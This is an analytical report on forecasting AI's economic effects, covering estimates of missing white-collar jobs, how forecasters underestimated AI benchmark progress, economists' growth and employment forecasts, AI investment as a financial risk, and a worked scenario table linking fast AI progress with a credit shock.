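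Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other problems with these studies. Adoption is hard to measure, since employees often use chatbots that the firm didn't buy. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, so AI can reduce hiring before a firm adopts it. This weakens the timing argument, because a hiring freeze in 2023 could be a response to what managers thought AI would be able to do by 2025. If an adopter takes customers from its rivals, the rivals' job losses are partly an effect of AI, but the studies use them to estimate what would have happened without it.

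Because ADP's data don't identify firms, the researchers couldn't do this kind of study and instead grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 19% in the states with the highest use. The decline was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This fits AI being the cause, but heavy users of AI are probably concentrated in the same places as technology and finance firms, which the end of cheap credit also hit.

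### Counting the missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown report that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. The researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired, and that AI may not explain the whole gap because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

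The shortfall is the gap between actual white-collar employment and a trend line extended seven years past its last data point, so a small error in the line's slope matters a great deal. If employment would have grown 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than the line assumes, the entire shortfall disappears. Slower growth is quite possible, because baby boomers are retiring, immigration has been falling since 2025, and firms may have moved jobs abroad that they once created at home.

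The estimated job shortfall also depends on which years set the trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 gives a lower trend because it includes the financial crisis, whereas 2010 to 2019 was one long expansion. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that core white-collar industries added 569,000 jobs a year in that expansion and that their employment has fallen 1.9% since November 2022. If they had kept adding jobs at that pace after November 2022, they would have had roughly 2.4 million more jobs by early 2026 than they did.

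Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimates in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that finance, information, and professional and business services are missing 3 million jobs. Even researchers at the same institute can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the industries and trend they choose. About 2 million of the 3 million are in professional and business services, which also includes temporary staffing agencies, cleaners and security guards.

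Levanon argues that the shortfall can't be an after-effect of the pandemic, because employment in these industries had returned to its earlier trend by late 2022 and only then fell behind. This is a fair reply to the idea that firms were just shedding extra staff, but it assumes that the earlier trend still applied in 2022, after interest rates had begun to rise. If higher rates permanently lowered the number of office workers that firms wanted, that location shift would produce the same shortfall without any AI.

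Output in the core white-collar industries has kept growing while employment has shrunk, so output per worker has risen. AI would have that effect, but so would moving work abroad or getting more work from people hired in 2021.

The payroll study allows a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall AI could explain through young workers. If one in ten white-collar workers is aged 22 to 25, slightly more than in the ADP data, and AI caused the whole 19% gap, that would account for 1.9% of white-collar jobs, or about 600,000. The 8-point gap that remains after adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates would account for about 250,000. For AI to explain all 1.5 million, the rest would have to be missing jobs for older workers, but in the ADP data employment of 35 to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

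## Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects

Forecasting AI's effect on the economy requires predicting how capable AI will become and how much output and employment will change as a result. Forecasters have a track record on AI capabilities because new test scores come out every few months. They have hardly any track record on the economic effects, because researchers still disagree about what AI has already done to white-collar hiring.

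### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

Four of the resolved questions were about tests of AI. MATH consists of maths contest problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

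| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is closer to what a single question would provide.

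Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

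Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The questions favoured these rules because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

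The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but they found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU and two other tests from the forecasting platform Hypermind. A year later the actual scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he says that he and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that machine learning researchers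 were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of newer forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025. The institute surveys the panel's computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years to track how their forecasts change. The table also includes three median forecasts for 2025 from a separate survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

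| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | +62 points |
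| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | +30 points |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | +$10 billion |

Every error is positive, so the forecasts share a common error, although the first is tiny. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most of the panel's. Oddly, he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the other survey's median for the end of 2025. The forecasters in that survey knew that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24%, and may have started from a higher figure than he did.

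Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, which was a structural break, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains in test scores as additive when they were closer to multiplicative. A score that doubles each period goes from 2% to 32% in four periods, but someone who adds two points each period expects only 10%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate.

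The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

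Some bold forecasts were also close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress, and actual progress has been 70–90% as fast. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

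Todd chose which forecasts to score, and nearly all of them depend on the speed of AI progress. The list therefore shows one large shared error, and it is weaker evidence of how accurate forecasters would be if progress slowed.

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024.

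### Forecasts of the economic effects

Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They have been right so far, but a forecast of no change would have been right too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on employment as small and mixed. They think the recent rise in productivity growth comes mostly from causes older than generative AI, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

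The most detailed survey of expectations about AI's economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they believe about the future, and conditional forecasts, which assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. The scenarios specify AI's capabilities but not how widely firms use it.

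The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The unconditional forecasts are close to average growth from 2021 to 2025, which was 2.4%. Most official and private forecasts for the years they cover are lower, close to 2%. The economists put the probability of moderate AI progress at 47%, slow progress at 39% and rapid progress at 14%.

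Forecasts of strong AI progress are compatible with forecasts of ordinary growth. A 14% chance that growth will be about one percentage point faster raises the mean forecast by only about 0.14 points and may not change the median at all. The economists also wrote that past technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would slow AI's spread.

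Employment forecasts follow the same pattern. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, or 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The 4.2-point gap between the rapid and slow forecasts is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

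The economists also expect white-collar jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 21.0% in 2030. White-collar employment has been falling since 2023, so this forecast could prove wrong before 2030.

It is unclear how much weight these numbers deserve, because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Those who did may think about AI differently from those who didn't. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for differences in interest or opinion.

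Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Academic estimates show the same kind of disagreement. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 studies, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI improves by the average cost saving on that work. If AI improves 5% of work and saves 15% on it, productivity rises by 0.75% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. If it improves 20% of work and saves 35%, productivity rises by 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. These inputs are illustrative, but the results are close to the published estimates, which are about 0.07 points a year for Acemoglu and 0.5 to 1.3 for Aghion and Bunel.

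Some people at AI companies expect much faster economic growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's capabilities are increasing extremely fast but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, still about twice the usual rate.

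### What the forecasts say about other shocks

The survey's respondents had to allow for everything else that might happen, including other shocks, in their unconditional forecasts, but they did not have to state how likely those shocks were or how much they would reduce growth. Some of the economists mentioned trade wars, climate change, ageing and falling immigration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, adds global conflicts and political instability to the list.

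The conditional forecasts have the same gap. A forecast of 3.3% growth if AI progress is rapid includes an average allowance for other harmful shocks, and two economists who agree on 3.3% may have very different shocks in mind.

On 4 December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2% and projected 3.3% for each of the next two years, despite higher energy prices. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD attributes part of this resilience to the boom in AI investment. The OECD also estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of people currently use it every day.

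The OECD went further than the other forecasters by modelling several shocks together. According to 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, an article on AI risks to the world economy in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, these were persistently high energy prices, a further fall in share prices and higher risk premiums (the extra return investors demand for risky assets). Together they would cut world growth in 2027 from 3.3% to about 2.6%. Bloomberg's economists modelled a different combination, in which US shares fall 20%, uncertainty and borrowing costs rise, and data centre construction pauses. In that scenario, world GDP is 1.3% lower in the first year and US growth almost stops.

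| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Other shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional growth of 2.5% (Karger and colleagues) | None | Included, but not stated |
| Growth of 3.3% with rapid AI (Karger and colleagues) | Rapid progress by 2030 | Included, but not stated |
| Productivity gains of 0.07 to 1.3 points a year (the 2024 studies) | A share of work and a cost saving | Left out |
| World growth 0.7 points lower (OECD) | A fall in share prices, which depend partly on AI | Energy prices and risk premiums, stated |
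| World GDP 1.3% lower (Bloomberg) | Data centre construction pauses | Share prices and borrowing costs, stated |

The last two are scenarios without probabilities. They also give only the total effect, so a reader can't tell how much energy, financial markets and the interaction between them each contribute to the OECD's 0.7 points.

### AI investment as a source of linked risk

So far AI has affected the US economy mainly through investment and share prices. Companies are spending heavily on computers and software, but imports of computers and chips offset much of that spending's contribution to GDP, according to *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on Econbrowser, the blog of the economists Menzie Chinn and James Hamilton. The post also cites a Bank of France study estimating that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025.

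In a slump, falling share prices would do more damage than falling AI investment. Chinn points out that if spending on AI equipment fell, imports would fall too, so the direct effect on GDP might be close to zero. Falling share prices would shrink households' wealth and lead them to spend less, by about 2.7 cents for every dollar lost, as the Bank of France study estimates. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by about $81 billion, less than half a percent of all consumer spending. Chinn concludes that this alone wouldn't make the economy shrink, but that disorder in financial markets could add to the damage.

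The OECD warned in its December outlook that companies are issuing more debt and using more complex financing to pay for AI investment. If the high returns they expect don't arrive on time, share prices could fall sharply, and the debt could deepen the fall and spread it through the financial system. AI firms also have close financial ties. Chipmakers, for example, invest in companies that buy their chips, so trouble at a customer would reduce both the chipmaker's sales and the value of its investment.

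Another weakness is how quickly the chips lose value. 冯 reports an OECD estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has been rising by 49% a year. A company that waits two years can then buy 2.2 times as much for the same money, so a two-year-old chip is worth about 45% of its original price if nothing else changes. Any lenders that accepted the chips as security lose protection just as fast. Rapid technical progress in AI hardware could therefore hurt the firms that borrowed to buy the previous generation.

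Shocks unrelated to AI can affect it through energy prices. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so a war that raises energy prices makes them more expensive to run. Higher energy prices also raise inflation, and if central banks respond by raising interest rates, AI companies pay more to refinance their debt. In 2026, according to Bloomberg's economists, the AI investment boom offset the drag on the world economy from conflict in the Middle East and higher borrowing costs. If AI investment fell, it would no longer offset that drag.

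In a survey of macroeconomists dated 30 November 2026, the most common forecast for the start of the next US recession was 2029 or later, and the likeliest cause was a collapse in AI spending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) notes that such a collapse may not be separable from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the S&P 500. Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026) reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects trouble sooner, with AI investment slowing in 2027 and falling in 2028, dragging down GDP.

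### A two-by-two scenario table

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict next year's growth and worries about two events, fast AI progress and a credit shock in which lending falls sharply. The growth figures in this example are invented.

| | No credit shock | Credit shock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI progress | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Fast AI progress | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Fast AI alone adds 1.5 points and the credit shock alone subtracts 1 point, so adding the separate effects gives 2.5% when both happen. The table shows 1.8%, so the interaction is −0.7 points. One reason to expect a negative interaction is that firms need credit to build data centres and reorganise their work around AI.

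Suppose the probability of fast AI progress is 0.4 and that of a credit shock is 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. But they may be positively or negatively correlated. Fast progress could make a credit shock more likely by encouraging companies to borrow more and by making older chips obsolete. Slow progress could also make one more likely, because lenders are counting on AI profits that might not arrive. The OECD's warning is about this second case.

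| Outcome | Growth | Independent | Shock likelier with fast AI | Shock likelier with ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | 42% | 54% | 34% |
| Fast AI only | 3.5% | 28% | 16% | 36% |
| Credit shock only | 1.0% | 18% | 6% | 26% |
| Both | 1.8% | 12% | 24% | 4% |
| Mean growth | | 2.22% | 2.13% | 2.27% |

All three columns have a 40% chance of fast AI and a 30% chance of a credit shock. Mean growth barely differs between them, but the chances of particular outcomes differ a lot. If a shock is likelier with fast AI, the chance of 3.5% growth falls from 28% to 16%. If it is likelier with ordinary AI, the chance of 1.0% growth, the worst outcome, rises from 18% to 26%. The median is 2.0% in every column, so a survey that asks only for a median forecast would miss these differences.

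The link between AI progress and a credit shock also changes conditional forecasts. If AI progress is fast, a forecaster should expect growth of 3.0% in the independent case, where a shock has a 30% chance. The forecast should be 2.5% if a shock is more likely when AI progress is fast, with a 60% chance, and 3.3% in the last column, where the chance is only 10%. The three forecasts reflect the same belief about AI's effect on growth and differ only in how likely a credit shock is to accompany fast progress. This makes it hard to read the economists' conditional forecasts as estimates of AI's effect.

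Separate forecasts of AI and of credit provide most of the numbers in the table: the two probabilities, growth in an ordinary year, and growth with each event alone. They don't provide the probability that both events happen, which was also missing from the contest on the war in Ukraine, or growth if both happen. Both are needed to calculate mean growth. If the two events' effects on growth simply added up, the mean would be 2.30% however closely the events were linked. With the interaction, it is 2.30% minus 0.7 percentage points times the probability of both.

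### Whether anyone can supply the missing numbers

One objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the joint probability of AI progress and other shocks, or how they would interact. There has never been a credit shock during fast AI progress, so there are no data on growth when both happen. Forecasters could borrow from earlier investment booms that ended in a crash, but analogies with the 1970s and with 2008 worked only for part of each episode. The table also grows quickly, since three speeds of AI progress, combined with the presence or absence of a credit shock, an energy shock and a trade war, make 24 outcomes.

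There is also no proven way to choose whose estimates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was not associated with any particular view of long-run risks. Only one of the outcomes in the table will happen, so the result will provide little evidence about the probabilities given to the others. COVID-19 modellers, by contrast, could compare 14 rounds of scenarios with what happened.

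The objection matters less for average growth than for the chances of unusual outcomes. With the two probabilities fixed at 0.4 and 0.3, the chance of both events can be anything from 0 to 0.3, so mean growth is between 2.09% and 2.30%. That range is much smaller than the typical one-point error in economists' year-ahead growth forecasts. But the chance of 3.5% growth could range from 10% to 40%. A government deciding how much tax revenue to count on, or a bank deciding how much capital to hold, needs to know whether that chance is closer to 10% or 40%.

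A forecast that leaves out the joint probability still depends on assumptions about how the events are related. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 assumes the events are independent, and adding their separate effects assumes the effects don't interact. Because AI investment depends on borrowing, both assumptions seem less plausible to me than a rough guess at a link, even though the link's direction is unclear.

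These numbers would be fairly easy to collect, because Karger and colleagues already ask for growth forecasts under three speeds of AI progress and check that each person's answers are consistent. To add a credit shock, they could ask each respondent how likely the shock is at each speed, and what growth would be with and without it. The answers might still be too imprecise to use. The economists' 80% range for growth with rapid AI progress in 2045–2049 is 1% to 7%, and few people that unsure about AI alone could distinguish a −0.7-point interaction between AI and the credit shock from zero.
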